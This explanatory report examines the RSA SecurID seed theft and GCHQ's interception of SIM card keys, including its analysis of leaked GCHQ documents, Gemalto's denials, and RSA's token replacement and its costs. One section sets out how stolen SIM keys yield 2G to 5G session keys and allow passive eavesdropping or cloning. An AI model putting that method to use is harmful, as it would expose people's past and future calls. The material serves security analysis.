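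The evidence that Northrop Grumman was attacked is even weaker. On 26 May the company shut down remote access to its network without warning and reset passwords across the organisation, according to one unnamed employee in Fox News' *Northrop Grumman May Have Been Hit by Cyberattack, Source Says*. The employee was only guessing that an attack was the reason, and a company spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny it. Northrop had good reason to take precautions even if nobody had attacked it. Lockheed had detected its intruder five days earlier, and Northrop had helped RSA investigate the theft in March, so it probably knew more about the danger than most customers did.

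According to Silicon UK, Coviello said in June 2011 that nothing indicated either case was related to the SecurID theft. He had an interest in keeping the list of victims short, and others suspected it was longer. A source with direct knowledge of the attacks told Reuters, in *Hackers hit Lockheed Martin networks*, that the hackers had used duplicate SecurID tokens to break into Lockheed and several other military contractors. Rick Moy, president of the testing company NSS Labs, told SC Magazine that he expected more victims to come forward because of what people had told him off the record. He found it odd that thieves would go to so much trouble for the seeds and then use them only once. Alexander's reference to "some" users outside the Defense Department also suggests more than one victim, but he named none.

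## How SIM keys travelled from card makers to operators and were intercepted

GCHQ collected many SIM keys by searching internet traffic it was already intercepting, so it didn't have to break into a company for them, as the thieves who took RSA's seeds did. GCHQ's secret internal paper *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010) describes the method and its results. It is one of eleven GCHQ documents that The Intercept published with its story in February 2015, and EFF's *20150219-Intercept-SIM Card Encryption Key Theft and Mobile Network Access* (2015) lists them all. The Intercept also reported that GCHQ had hacked into Gemalto's own network, but the evidence for that is much weaker and comes mainly from one slide.

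### The route of a Ki

Operators usually buy SIM cards with the keys (Ki) already in them because this is cheaper than programming the cards themselves. A Ki reaches the operator in four steps.

1. The operator orders a batch of cards and tells the card maker which IMSIs to use.
2. The personalisation centre generates a Ki for each card and writes it into the chip together with the IMSI.
3. The cards travel to the operator as freight. Separately, the card maker sends a file that lists the IMSI and Ki of every card in the batch.
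4. The operator loads the file into its home location register, the subscriber database that its network uses to check each card.

The file in step 3 is small. Gemalto shipped 450,000 cards from Mexico to Deutsche Telekom in one consignment in 2011, according to records that The Intercept obtained. An IMSI has up to 15 digits and a 128-bit Ki takes 32 characters to write, so a plain list of both for the whole consignment would take about 22 megabytes. Real files often hold more. A sample from GCHQ's intercepts also has columns for the phone number, the card's serial number, its PINs and the codes that unlock the card after too many wrong PIN attempts.

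To steal keys from inside a card maker or an operator, a spy has to break into that company and risk discovery. But a key file sent over the internet crosses networks that neither company controls. Someone who copies it on the way leaves no trace in either company's logs, and the original still arrives. The same interception equipment works against every card maker and operator whose traffic passes through it. RSA's encrypted CDs were safer in this respect because a spy would have had to intercept each parcel separately.

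Strong encryption would have made the intercepted files useless, but GCHQ found that companies often used simple methods that one of its teams could break, and occasionally used no encryption at all. One reason was that the industry had introduced SIM cards to ensure accurate billing and prevent fraud. Green told The Intercept that phone companies probably didn't treat the keys as essential to security. Because they were worried about fraud, they had little reason to expect that someone was reading their suppliers' email.

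### Searching intercepted traffic for keys

GCHQ analysts had been searching by hand for keys in UDAQ, the agency's repository of intercepted internet traffic. They looked for messages in which "Ki" and "IMSI" appeared close together, an effective search because the recipient of a key file needs column labels to read it. A search might return several thousand messages, perhaps a few hundred of them useful. In the best case, an analyst found a list of several hundred thousand keys.

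Between January and April 2010, GCHQ tested whether a program could do this work. The program requested every message from a two-week period that contained both terms close together, which took five to ten minutes. It then searched the text for lines that contained an IMSI and a Ki, in any layout. It also recorded which networks the IMSIs belonged to and collected every email address in the messages. Another GCHQ team decoded the results and decrypted any keys that were still encrypted.

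GCHQ ran the program on six consecutive periods.

| Period ending | Intercepted items containing keys | Email addresses found in them | IMSI and Ki pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2010 | 18 | 130 | 7,802 |
| 28 January 2010 | 39 | 4 | 8,960 |
| 11 February 2010 | 42 | 18 | 1,809 |
| 25 February 2010 | 50 | 4 | 2,348 |
| 11 March 2010 | 3 | 6 | 84,937 |
| 25 March 2010 | 8 | 9 | 473 |
| Total | 160 | 154 different addresses | 106,329 |

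The periods overlap by about a day, so the total may count a few pairs twice. Some of the Kis may also still have been encrypted when the program found them. But GCHQ could get more keys from its intercepts than the trial found, because the program had no access to files whose passwords GCHQ had recovered. The system it ran on wasn't cleared for them.

A single Somali network accounts for 84,874 of the pairs, or 80 percent. Somali operators were not on GCHQ's list of interest, and GCHQ thought its analysts would probably have missed this batch. However, it shared the keys with the NSA. Two Afghan networks, AWCC and TDCA, supplied most of the rest. Iran had about 1,300 hits, Yemen just under 1,000, India 156, Serbia 108 and Iceland 104. These smaller figures are approximate because they seem to count some cards more than once. In the last period, for example, TDCA alone had 809 hits, although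 the program found only 473 different IMSIs in total.

The Intercept overinterpreted some of these numbers. It reported that in one two-week period GCHQ "accessed the emails of 130 people" and got keys from ten countries. The 130 are email addresses that the program found in messages containing keys, and could include anyone copied in. The ten are network codes, and several can belong to one country.

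GCHQ also compared the program with an analyst who searched by hand for AWCC's keys over two weeks in March and April. The analyst found 14 items and the program found 12, but only three were the same. The program missed the analyst's other 11 because they didn't contain the word "IMSI", and most also had the IMSI and the Ki on separate lines.

The items in this comparison were mostly everyday business messages, several of them about new activations or replacement SIM cards. One, which GCHQ linked to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, dealt with an inconsistency in an operator's subscriber database and exposed the keys of 83 MTN Yemen subscribers. Even if a card maker encrypted its deliveries perfectly, the operator's staff could still put the same keys in an unprotected email months later.

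Each search also gave GCHQ new people to watch. It ranked the 154 addresses by how often they appeared, and the top one belonged to someone at Huawei it had not known about. Other promising addresses included a Gmail account and what looked like an Ericsson employee's private account.

In early 2010, the method worked badly against two Pakistani networks, Mobilink and Telenor, although the paper's appendix lists ten hits in the last period for PMCL, the company behind Mobilink. GCHQ suggested that the networks might be using more secure transfers, or that it was monitoring the wrong people. However, it already had a store of keys from both networks.

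### How 106,329 keys became "millions"

According to The Intercept, the agencies harvested "millions of keys" in the three months the documents cover. The six periods of the trial add up to only 106,329. A GCHQ slide about the same trial, *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial*, lists 300,000 keys for a Somali provider, and The Intercept wrote that GCHQ had reached this number by June. Replacing the paper's 84,874 with this figure raises the total to about 321,000, still far from millions.

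The slide is also less reliable than the paper. It lists "no false positives" among the trial's successes, but the paper's appendix marks more than a dozen network codes as invalid, including 111111 and 123454, so the program must have wrongly identified some numbers as IMSIs.

The "millions" probably come from a bar chart in the paper. The chart compares the trial with all the keys GCHQ had obtained for twelve operators between January and March 2010. Its scale runs up to ten million, which suggests at least one bar was above a million. But these totals include large batches that GCHQ's partners had supplied on request, and GCHQ had difficulty estimating when the partners had collected them. GCHQ may well have acquired millions of keys in those three months, but the paper doesn't show that it intercepted anything like that number.

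The totals also include keys that GCHQ had generated itself. The agency wrote that a small number of Kis could often serve as seeds "to generate much larger batches", without explaining how. If a factory chooses its keys at random, knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others, so some card makers or operators were presumably computing their keys with a formula that GCHQ had worked out. Such a formula is worse than the master secret that Bellovin warned token makers about, because a thief would have had to steal the master secret.

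Breaking into an operator could yield far more keys than GCHQ's program found in its three-month trial. The Intercept mentions an earlier report that Australia's signals intelligence agency had stolen some 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator, about 17 times as many.

### How many of the keys were Gemalto's

The published figures don't show how many of the intercepted keys came from Gemalto's cards. *NSA and GCHQ stealing SIM card keys* (2015), an analysis on the blog Electrospaces, pointed out that the documents do not specifically link the collected keys to Gemalto. According to the analysis, some probably came from Gemalto's competitors.

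Six days after The Intercept's story appeared, Gemalto (2015) accepted that an operation by the NSA and GCHQ "probably happened" but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. The company said it had widely introduced a secure transfer system by 2010, so only rare exceptions could have exposed its files. It also said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one.

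This second point means that most of the pairs in the trial's results didn't come from Gemalto's cards. Without the Somali batch, only about 21,000 pairs remain, and some of those must also have come from other card makers' cards. But Gemalto didn't deny supplying the other eight operators, or say how many of their cards it had made.

GCHQ's paper also supports the claim about secure transfers. In a footnote, GCHQ said that strong encryption products such as PGP were increasingly common, and that large SIM suppliers used them "as standard" to exchange card data with operators. The Intercept quoted the first half of this footnote but left out the second, which helped Gemalto. Another GCHQ document describes a Gemalto employee in Thailand who was sending PGP-encrypted files. GCHQ considered him a good place to start if it wanted to expand its operations against the company, but did not claim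 to have decrypted the files.

Gemalto overstated its case about Pakistan. It claimed the documents showed that interception didn't work against operators with secure transfers, and supported this with The Intercept's own phrase, "failed to produce results against Pakistani networks". GCHQ had offered secure transfers only as one possible explanation for the failure, and it already held keys from those networks.

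Gemalto also cited the paper's statistic that only 2 percent of "exchanges of encryption keys" (38 of 1,719) came from SIM suppliers. It used this table:

| Type of organisation | Associations with key traffic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware companies | 743 | 43% |
| Network operators | 603 | 35% |
| Email providers such as Gmail | 298 | 17% |
| SIM suppliers | 38 | 2% |
| Other or unknown | 37 | 2% |

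The table counts how often email addresses of each type appeared with keys in the intercepted traffic, not the number of keys or messages. A message about one subscriber with five people copied in could add more to these figures than a file of 80,000 keys sent to one person. The Somali batch contained four-fifths of all the keys but came from a period when the program found only six addresses. GCHQ warned that a high score did not necessarily mean more keys.

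The table's categories can also hide a SIM supplier's involvement. GCHQ noted that the people using Gmail and similar services might work for any of the other organisations, including the SIM suppliers. If an operator forwarded the keys of Gemalto's cards to Huawei, the table would list an operator and a hardware company but no SIM supplier.

The figures also cover only traffic that GCHQ could find and read. If a card maker encrypted a whole file with PGP, a search for the words "IMSI" and "Ki" would miss it. The table therefore cannot show what share of all key exchanges involved SIM suppliers. SIM suppliers do seem to have appeared rarely in the readable traffic, which fits the footnote about PGP. GCHQ thought so too, but also recommended checking whether its list of SIM suppliers to monitor was up to date.

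### The claim that GCHQ had Gemalto's "entire network"

According to The Intercept, GCHQ claimed in a slide that it had planted malware on several Gemalto computers, and wrote, "we believe we have their entire network". If this included the machines that generated the keys, GCHQ could have copied the keys of hundreds of operators there, and encrypting the deliveries would not have protected those keys.

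Some early commentary assumed that the agencies had taken keys on this scale. Schneier, in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*, described the theft as covering the keys "for billions of cell phones", though he added that people were still working out what the story meant. Gemalto was producing about 2 billion cards a year, so the NSA and GCHQ would have had to copy the keys for nearly every card it made, and no published document shows that they did.

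GCHQ's plans suggest that the breach of Gemalto, described in a document that The Intercept dates to 2010, had not given it control of the company's "core data repositories" or personalisation centres, since it was still trying to reach them in 2011. That year it began an operation called HIGHLAND FLING, which targeted the email accounts of Gemalto's employees in France and Poland. It wanted to get into the French headquarters and reach the repositories, and it hoped that the Polish accounts would lead to one or more personalisation centres.

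A GCHQ wiki page from May 2011 lists Gemalto sites in more than a dozen countries, but *NSA and GCHQ stealing SIM card keys* notes that the page doesn't make clear whether GCHQ had hacked any of them. Gemalto said that a list of its personalisation centres in the documents was wrong because it included Japan, Colombia and Italy, where the company had none at the time. Such an error would suggest that whoever compiled the list didn't have a full view of Gemalto's network.

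Gemalto reported two sophisticated intrusions from 2010 that it now thought could be related to the operation. In June, it noticed somebody trying to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July, somebody sent an operator emails that appeared to come from Gemalto, with an attachment that could download malware. Gemalto also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees in regular contact with customers. The dates fit The Intercept's account, in which GCHQ and the NSA set up a joint team in April 2010 to penetrate the networks of SIM makers and operators.

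Gemalto said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys. It said it had found no breach in the systems that handled SIM cards, which it kept isolated from each other and from external networks. RSA's staff had described their manufacturing network similarly, although it was linked to a server connected to the internet. Gemalto's key files also had to leave its isolated network, and the company did not explain how. Employees who dealt with customers may have known, which would have made their computers worth attacking even if they held no keys.

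The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), published on the same day as the company's statement, reported objections from security experts. Ronald Prins, co-founder of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, said a true forensic investigation of such a complex environment was impossible in six days. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union thought Gemalto had only asked its security team which attacks it had detected over the years, which would not reveal the successful ones. Green called Gemalto's effort "not an investigation at all" and rejected the company's claim that stolen keys were useless against 3G and 4G networks.

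Soghoian's objection is strong because Gemalto based its findings on the published documents and its own monitoring records. Those records could not show whether GCHQ had copied files sent over the open internet, and they would show a break-in only if Gemalto had noticed it. When The Intercept first contacted the company, its security team looked for traces of the hack and found none. A week later, Gemalto connected GCHQ to two incidents in its records that it had been unable to attribute when they happened.

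GCHQ probably got into Gemalto's office network, since the slide and the company's own records both indicate that it did. It is unknown whether GCHQ then reached the keys, because the published documents don't show that it did and a six-day investigation could not rule it out.

### Official inquiries

No government appears to have published a finding that settles the matter. The Intercept reported that the Australian privacy commissioner had opened an investigation and that members of the Dutch and European parliaments had called for others. Gemalto's chief executive, Olivier Piou, decided against suing, saying the company's conclusions would be difficult to prove legally.

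The Netherlands, where Gemalto had its legal seat, went furthest in its response. The interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, asked the AIVD, the Dutch domestic intelligence service, to investigate. On 26 February 2015 the government told parliament in the AIVD's *Simkaarten Gemalto* (2015) that it saw no reason at that point to advise people to replace their SIM cards. In March Plasterk answered questions from members of parliament in a letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2015). He expected the investigation to take several months and planned to report the results through the usual channels for intelligence matters, to keep the AIVD's knowledge and methods secret.

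Plasterk wrote that he had no reason at the time to doubt Gemalto's statement that 3G and 4G networks were safe, although the AIVD had not finished its work. He would not say how many keys the NSA might have. He also corrected a member of parliament who believed GCHQ had confirmed the hack. The agency had said only that it obeyed the law.

Members also asked what safeguards applied to the production of SIM cards and who enforced them. Plasterk replied that the cards followed international technical standards, but that nobody supervised how companies applied them. Dutch law instead required each operator to make sure its card supplier was secure enough. However, an operator could do little about a supplier's other customers, or about an equipment maker's employee who received keys by email.

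## What an attacker could do with a stolen SIM key

Someone who has the Ki of a 2G SIM card can decrypt the subscriber's calls, including calls recorded before the theft. On 3G and later networks, the thief usually needs another secret, OPc. Gemalto claimed in February 2015 that 3G and 4G cards "could not be affected" by the theft of their keys. This was wrong, although GCHQ may have lacked the OPc values it needed to use the 3G keys it intercepted.

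### 2G networks

A 2G network checks a SIM card by challenge and response. The challenge is a random number called RAND, which the card uses in two calculations:

response = A3(Ki, RAND)

session key = A8(Ki, RAND)

Each operator chooses its own functions for A3 and A8. The phone sends back the 32-bit response. The phone and the network encrypt what follows with the 64-bit session key, which neither sends over the air.

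RAND has to travel unencrypted because the phone and the network need it to work out the encryption key. 3GPP's *Subscriber identity authentication*, part of the specifications from the main standards body for mobile networks, places this exchange before encryption starts. RAND is useless without the Ki, but an eavesdropper who has the Ki can put both into A8 and get the same session key as the phone. The eavesdropper only has to listen, so neither the operator nor the subscriber can detect the attack.

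A stolen Ki works equally well on old recordings. An eavesdropper can record RAND and the encrypted call, steal the Ki years later and then calculate the session key. The recording has to include the right RAND, which the network may have sent some time before the call, since networks don't authenticate a phone every time it is used. The recordings need little storage. A 2G call carries speech at about 13 kilobits a second in each direction, so someone who talks for 100 minutes a month produces about 230 megabytes a year.

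Christopher Soghoian told The Intercept that stolen keys were like "a time machine" because an agency could use them to listen to calls recorded before it took an interest in the caller. Green gave the example of someone who puts a device in front of the United Nations, records everything sent over the air and steals the keys afterwards.

The eavesdropper has to be close enough to pick up the radio signal because, as Keith Martin, a cryptographer at Royal Holloway, explained in TechCentral, the encryption covers only the link between the phone and the nearest mast. Intelligence agencies do this with antennas on embassy roofs. A stolen Ki also doesn't help against apps such as Signal that encrypt calls and messages with their own keys.

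The mobile system limits the damage from some smaller thefts. When a subscriber travels abroad, the home operator keeps the Ki and sends the foreign network sets of values, each containing a RAND, the expected response and the session key. A thief who steals one set can decrypt only the traffic that uses its session key, whereas the Ki lets a thief calculate the session key for any RAND the card has ever received.

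### How 3G and 4G compute their keys

The 3G and later standards call the card's secret K instead of Ki. Operators may choose their own functions here too, but 3GPP offers a ready-made set called MILENAGE, built on the AES encryption algorithm. MILENAGE uses a 128-bit constant, OP, which an operator normally chooses once for all its subscribers. 3GPP's *Update to Specification of MILENAGE algorithm set* (2000) gives the formulas. E_K(x) is x encrypted with AES under the key K, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or, and rot(x, n) is x rotated by n bits.

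1. OPc = OP ⊕ E_K(OP). The card maker usually calculates this once and stores the result on the card.
2. TEMP = E_K(RAND ⊕ OPc).
3. CK = E_K(rot(TEMP ⊕ OPc, 32) ⊕ 2) ⊕ OPc. This is the encryption key.
4. IK = E_K(rot(TEMP ⊕ OPc, 64) ⊕ 4) ⊕ OPc. This is the integrity key, which protects messages against alteration.

The card computes its response with a similar formula. A thief who has K and OPc and has intercepted RAND can compute both session keys with only three AES encryptions (steps 2 to 4), which take a computer a tiny fraction of a second.

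3G also introduced mutual authentication. A 2G phone cannot check the network, so it will connect to a fake mast. A 3G network has to send a second value, AUTN, along with RAND. AUTN contains a sequence number, masked with another value computed from K, and a 64-bit MAC computed with the card's secrets. The card checks the MAC and then checks that the sequence number is in the expected range, which stops an attacker from replaying an old challenge. Before agencies had the keys, they could get around this check by jamming the 3G or 4G signal so that nearby phones fell back to 2G, but jamming leaves traces that other countries' security services can detect.

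Mutual authentication does not stop a thief who has K and OPc. Each side authenticates itself by showing that it knows K, which 3GPP's *Security features* describes as "available only to" the card and the operator's authentication centre, but after a theft the thief knows K too. A passive listener can ignore the MAC, because CK and IK depend only on K, OPc and RAND. A thief who wants to set up a fake mast can unmask the sequence number in a genuine challenge and choose a slightly higher one.

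4G adds another step, described in *Cheatsheets for Authentication and Key Agreements in 2G, 3G, 4G, and 5G* (Nakarmi, 2021). The phone and the operator feed CK and IK into another function, together with the network's identity and the masked sequence number, to produce a 256-bit key from which they derive the encryption keys. This prevents one network from using session keys meant for another. But the mast broadcasts the network's identity, and AUTN contains the masked sequence number, so the listener already has both.

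### What 5G changes

On older networks a phone sometimes has to send its IMSI unencrypted, so anyone with the right radio equipment can find out who is nearby. A 5G phone can encrypt this identity with its home operator's public key, and only that operator can decrypt it. An eavesdropper without stolen keys then sees a different string each time.

A thief with a key database can still identify the subscriber. AUTN's MAC depends on K, so the thief can recompute it with each stolen K and OPc and see which card matches. Suppose the thief has the secrets of 2 billion cards, about as many as Gemalto made in a year. The MAC has 64 bits, so the chance that any wrong card matches is

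2,000,000,000 / 2^64 ≈ 1 in 9 billion.

The search would also be quick. According to a document cited by The Intercept, the NSA could process 12 to 22 million keys a second in 2009, though it is unclear from the article what this processing involved. At 12 million a second, a thief could check the keys of all 2 billion cards in less than three minutes. The matching entry in the stolen file would also contain the IMSI.

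The session keys in 5G still depend on K. The phone and the network derive them from CK and IK through a longer series of steps that also uses the network's name and the subscriber's identity. The phone's public-key encryption protects only the identity and adds no secret to the session keys.

| Network | Secrets a thief needs | Other values in the session keys | Does the phone check the network? |
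|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | Ki | RAND | No |
| 3G | K and OPc | RAND | Yes |
| 4G | K and OPc | RAND, network identity, masked sequence number | Yes |
| 5G | K and OPc | As in 4G, plus the subscriber's identity | Yes |

The table assumes that the thief knows the operator's algorithms and that 3G and later networks use MILENAGE. Each value in the third column is either sent over the air or available in a typical stolen key file.

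*RFC 9678* (Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson, 2025), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, calls the effects of a stolen long-term key on ordinary 5G authentication "devastating". An attacker with the key can decrypt 5G traffic recorded earlier, eavesdrop on all future traffic without transmitting anything, and impersonate either the phone or the network.

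### Were 3G and 4G cards safe, as Gemalto claimed?

To eavesdrop on 3G or 4G communications with a stolen SIM key, a thief also needs OPc and knowledge of the operator's algorithms. Gemalto gave a different reason why stolen 3G and 4G keys would not allow spying, arguing that anyone who had intercepted them "would not be able to connect to the networks". That conclusion doesn't follow, because an eavesdropper doesn't have to connect. Gemalto accepted that stolen keys would make spying possible on 2G, where a listener doesn't need to connect either.

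A thief who intercepted a key file might not have OPc. An operator that knows its OP can calculate each card's OPc from that card's K, so the card maker doesn't have to include OPc in the file. A thief with only K could not calculate the session keys without OPc, which is 128 bits long and too long to guess. This is the best argument for Gemalto's position, but the company referred only to "additional encryption" in 3G and 4G and to the custom algorithms that some operators use.

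However, OPc adds little protection because one OP usually covers all of an operator's subscribers. A thief who obtains OP needs only one encryption per stolen K to calculate its OPc. A card maker that calculates OPc must know OP, so a thief inside the factory could take both K and OP. Some cards may store OP, and taking one apart would reveal it, which is why 3GPP recommends storing only OPc on the card. But 3GPP designed MILENAGE to be secure even if OP is public, and its *Specification of the MILENAGE algorithm set* (2025) describes a secret OP as "one more hurdle in the attacker's path".

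An operator can also change MILENAGE's constants, replace AES with another cipher or design all the functions itself. A thief would then have to find out what the operator had done. But every card contains the algorithm, and anyone can buy a card. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Cloning 3G/4G SIM Cards with a PC and an Oscilloscope*, recovered K, OPc and the operator's constants from cards by measuring their power consumption. They concluded that adding such secrets to a cipher "does not necessarily add more security". Their method requires the physical card and reveals K and OPc for that card only, but an operator that customises the constants would normally use the same ones on many cards.

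In response to Gemalto, Green said that "no encryption mechanism stands up to key theft", The Intercept reported. He argued that Gemalto either believed nobody could have stolen the additional keys or was relying on GCHQ and the NSA being unable to reverse-engineer secret algorithms. He thought this might be reasonable to say about a gang of hackers but not about those two agencies. He had also pointed out that spies can break 2G encryption in other ways but would need the keys for 3G and 4G. Stolen keys are therefore most useful against 3G and 4G networks, which Gemalto considered safe.

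Custom algorithms make mass surveillance harder, as Gemalto argued, because an agency has to work out each operator's system separately. This is a reasonable argument for using them, but it does not mean that the cards "could not be affected".

It is less clear whether GCHQ could decrypt 3G traffic with the keys it intercepted in 2010. In its paper on the trial, GCHQ wrote that Ki values were required to decrypt GSM, the main 2G standard, and listed extending the search to UMTS, the main 3G standard, as future work. The paper's sample file has a column for Ki but none for OPc. One column is labelled "Opcode(Short)", but a short integer is usually 16 bits, too small for OPc. GCHQ's slide about the trial lists three other kinds of key, KiC, Kid and Kik, which appear to be the ones operators use to manage cards remotely.

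Other details suggest that 3G subscribers were at risk. The trial found keys for an Icelandic provider that GCHQ called "Nova 3G". The program also tried to keep any column headings it found, so GCHQ could have obtained OPc whenever a company put it in the same file. GCHQ planned to collect UMTS keys, so it presumably thought they were useful. GCHQ also claimed to have broken into operators' authentication servers, where an intruder with full control could get K, OPc and any custom algorithm together.

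Gemalto was therefore wrong to rule out any effect on 3G and 4G cards. A file with only IMSIs and Ks would not have been enough to decrypt calls on a network that used MILENAGE with a secret OP, but Gemalto could not know that GCHQ had nothing else. The newer cards also work on 2G networks. If an operator's 2G algorithm needed only the Ki, a subscriber whose phone fell back to 2G would have been as exposed as someone with an old card.

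Gemalto said stolen 2G keys would have been of limited use because most 2G cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. That would limit how long a thief could listen to new calls or impersonate the subscriber, but the thief could still decrypt calls recorded while the card was in use, even after the subscriber had thrown it away.

### Cloning a card

A thief can also use the stolen secrets to make a duplicate card. Yu and his co-authors made calls with a duplicate and used it to reset the password of an account with Alipay, the Chinese payment service. A criminal could use such a card to run up charges on the subscriber's bill or receive login codes sent by text message. But the duplicate has to connect to the network, which gives the operator a chance to notice it.

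Arkko and colleagues point out that active attacks, such as impersonating the network, take more resources than passive listening and are easier to detect, particularly on a large scale. An agency that wants to monitor many people without being discovered would therefore prefer to listen passively.

### Why replacing the card is not enough

Replacing a SecurID token makes its stolen seed useless for future logins, as the attackers at Lockheed Martin apparently found. Codes from past logins have expired, so they are useless too. The intruder may already have used the seed to steal files, but cannot use it to learn more from a recording of somebody else's login than the recording already contains, such as that user's PIN.

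A new SIM card has a new K, which protects future calls but not those already recorded. Suppose a subscriber got a card in 2008, a spy agency stole its K in 2010, and the operator replaced the card in 2015 after reading about the theft. The agency could have listened live for five years. It could also decrypt anything it or a partner had recorded since 2008, including calls from before the theft. The operator cannot take back those recordings or find out whether they exist.

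If RSA's customers had replaced every token before the thieves used the seeds, the theft would have done them little harm. But an operator that replaced every SIM card on the day of a theft would still leave years of past calls exposed. Arkko and colleagues specify an optional extension that would give 5G authentication forward secrecy, so that stealing K would no longer reveal earlier traffic, but it cannot protect calls made without it.

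## How RSA and Gemalto responded

RSA announced the theft of its SecurID data the day after becoming sure of it, but took nearly three months to offer most customers new tokens. Gemalto learned of the operation against it from journalists, about five years after the operation began, and announced no recall of SIM cards.

### RSA's advice in March 2011

RSA belonged to the data-storage company EMC. EMC's *Form 8-K* (2011), a notice to the US financial regulator dated 17 March, contains Coviello's open letter and a note to customers headed "Required Actions for SecurID Installations". In both, RSA wrote that the attackers had extracted "certain information" about SecurID, but did not mention seeds. RSA was confident that this information did not allow "a successful direct attack" on any customer, but warned that it could be used to weaken SecurID as part of a broader attack. EMC expected no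 material effect on its financial results.

In the note, RSA urged customers to act immediately and listed nine measures, which did not include replacing tokens. Most were ordinary good practice, such as installing security updates, limiting administrators' powers and warning employees about suspicious emails.

RSA's president, Tom Heiser, said in October that the company had also contacted 17,000 customers and partners directly, according to Silicon UK's *RSA Says SecurID Was Hacked By A ‘Nation State’*. At least 30,000 organisations used SecurID, so many must have heard the news some other way. Route Fifty's *After hack, security of RSA SecurID tokens in the hands of customers* (2011) reports that RSA briefed some customers under non-disclosure agreements.

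Within days, RSA gave customers more specific advice, telling them to use random PINs of eight characters if possible, lock a user out after three failed attempts and check their servers' logs for unusual numbers of failures. These measures work well against guessing. With three attempts, an attacker has a 1 in 3,300 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN, but only a 1 in 33 million chance with eight digits. The measures do much less against an attacker who records what a user types, because a long PIN is as easy to record as a short one. Someone who has both the PIN and the seed also gets in on the first attempt, so the log shows no failures.

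### Who was offered new tokens

RSA treated the defence industry differently from the start. In the *Q2 FY2011 Earnings Call Transcript* (2011), EMC's chief financial officer, David Goulden, said RSA had identified defence companies and related government agencies as the likely targets, so its recommendations to them had included replacing tokens. Coviello's June letter, quoted in Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*, described this as replacement "on an accelerated timetable". RSA had told other customers that they didn't need new tokens.

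That changed on 6 June, three days after Lockheed Martin publicly linked the attack on its network to the theft from RSA. Coviello offered replacement tokens to customers "with concentrated user bases typically focused on protecting intellectual property and corporate networks", as ITPro quotes him. These were, in practice, organisations that gave tokens to their own employees. RSA offered additional monitoring to banks and other firms that gave tokens to consumers.

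| Customers | Before June 2011 | From June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence companies and related agencies | Security advice and new tokens | New tokens |
| Other organisations protecting their own networks | Security advice | New tokens on request |
| Firms protecting consumers' financial transactions | Security advice, and extra checks in some cases | Transaction monitoring on request |

Coviello told the Wall Street Journal that RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011). Sophos pointed out that much of the press had reported a wholesale replacement, although RSA's wording left some doubt about that. According to Goulden's figures, the offer covered the vast majority of RSA's customers but only about a third of the tokens, because a small number of consumer-facing firms had the other two thirds.

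Transaction monitoring, or risk-based authentication, checks for signs of fraud, such as an unfamiliar computer or an unusual payment, and can require further proof of identity. RSA argued that the thieves were probably not after money and that the stolen information was less useful against individual consumers. Monitoring could also catch fraud unrelated to SecurID, but it left the old seeds in use. If 40 million tokens were in circulation, about 27 million were not covered by the replacement offer.

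Eligible customers also had to ask RSA themselves. In *RSA SecurID Do Over*, a Microsoft blogger named Ned warned readers that RSA would not necessarily contact them and gave the telephone numbers to call.

Lockheed's token replacement is the best documented. In early June, a spokesperson said that new tokens were "in the mail today" and that the company would finish replacing all 45,000 by the following week, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Lockheed also reset every user's password and added another layer of security to remote logins. The Defense Department replaced all its RSA tokens too, as Alexander told the Senate. The total number of tokens RSA replaced is unclear because EMC reported the programme's cost but not the number replaced.

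### Why RSA could not replace every token quickly

A SecurID token with only a display cannot receive a new seed over a network, so RSA couldn't give existing tokens new seeds. It had to make and ship new tokens, and each customer had to load the new seeds onto its server and get each token to the right employee.

RSA had stopped distributing tokens in March while it strengthened its security, and said only that it expected to resume "soon". For a time, customers who wanted to replace their SecurID tokens couldn't get new ones from RSA, the only company that made them.

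A rough calculation shows how large the task was in June. A third of 40 million is about 13 million tokens. EMC's *Form 10-Q* (2011), its report for the second quarter, says the company expected to finish most of the work by the end of the year, 208 days after the offer. If every eligible customer accepted, RSA would have had to make about

13,300,000 / 208 ≈ 64,000 extra tokens a day.

If a token normally lasted four years, RSA would have been making about 10 million a year, or 27,000 a day, to replace those that expired. The June offer would have required more than twice that rate on top of normal production. Replacing all 40 million by the same date would have required about seven times that rate. A year later, the rival vendor SecurEnvoy wrote in *The RSA Security breach* of a "reported seven-fold increase" in RSA's token production, but gave no source.

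Few tokens were available at first, so it made sense to send them to defence contractors before anyone else. The shortage may also have influenced the decision to offer consumer-facing firms monitoring instead, although Goulden did not give it as a reason.

Channel Insider's *SecurID Breach* reported that customers would face considerable costs even with free replacement tokens, because many had handed out their tokens gradually over several years and would now have to replace them all in one programme.

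### What the programme cost EMC

EMC took a charge of $66.3 million in the second quarter of 2011 for the expanded programme. Goulden said this covered new tokens for every corporate customer that wanted them and monitoring for every consumer-facing customer that wanted it. The figure was an estimate, and EMC had yet to pay most of it.

The charge did not include the money EMC had already set aside in the first quarter to investigate the attack, strengthen its systems and help customers. EMC never disclosed that amount, but Goulden told an analyst that the fall in RSA's profit margin gave a rough idea of it and that "it wasn't a small number". RSA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products and services, fell to 54.1 percent in that quarter from 67.6 percent a year earlier, eWEEK reports. On revenue of about $174 million, that drop is worth roughly $24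 million, which brings the total with the second-quarter charge to about $90 million.

EMC set aside more money than it needed. In July 2011, EMC (2011) put the after-tax cost of the special charge at $56 million. A year later, it expected to add $18 million to its 2012 profit by releasing the unneeded part of the reserve, according to StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012). If tax affected both figures in the same way, the release was worth about $21 million before tax, and the total cost falls to around $70 million. Either fewer customers accepted the offer than EMC had expected, or helping each one cost less.

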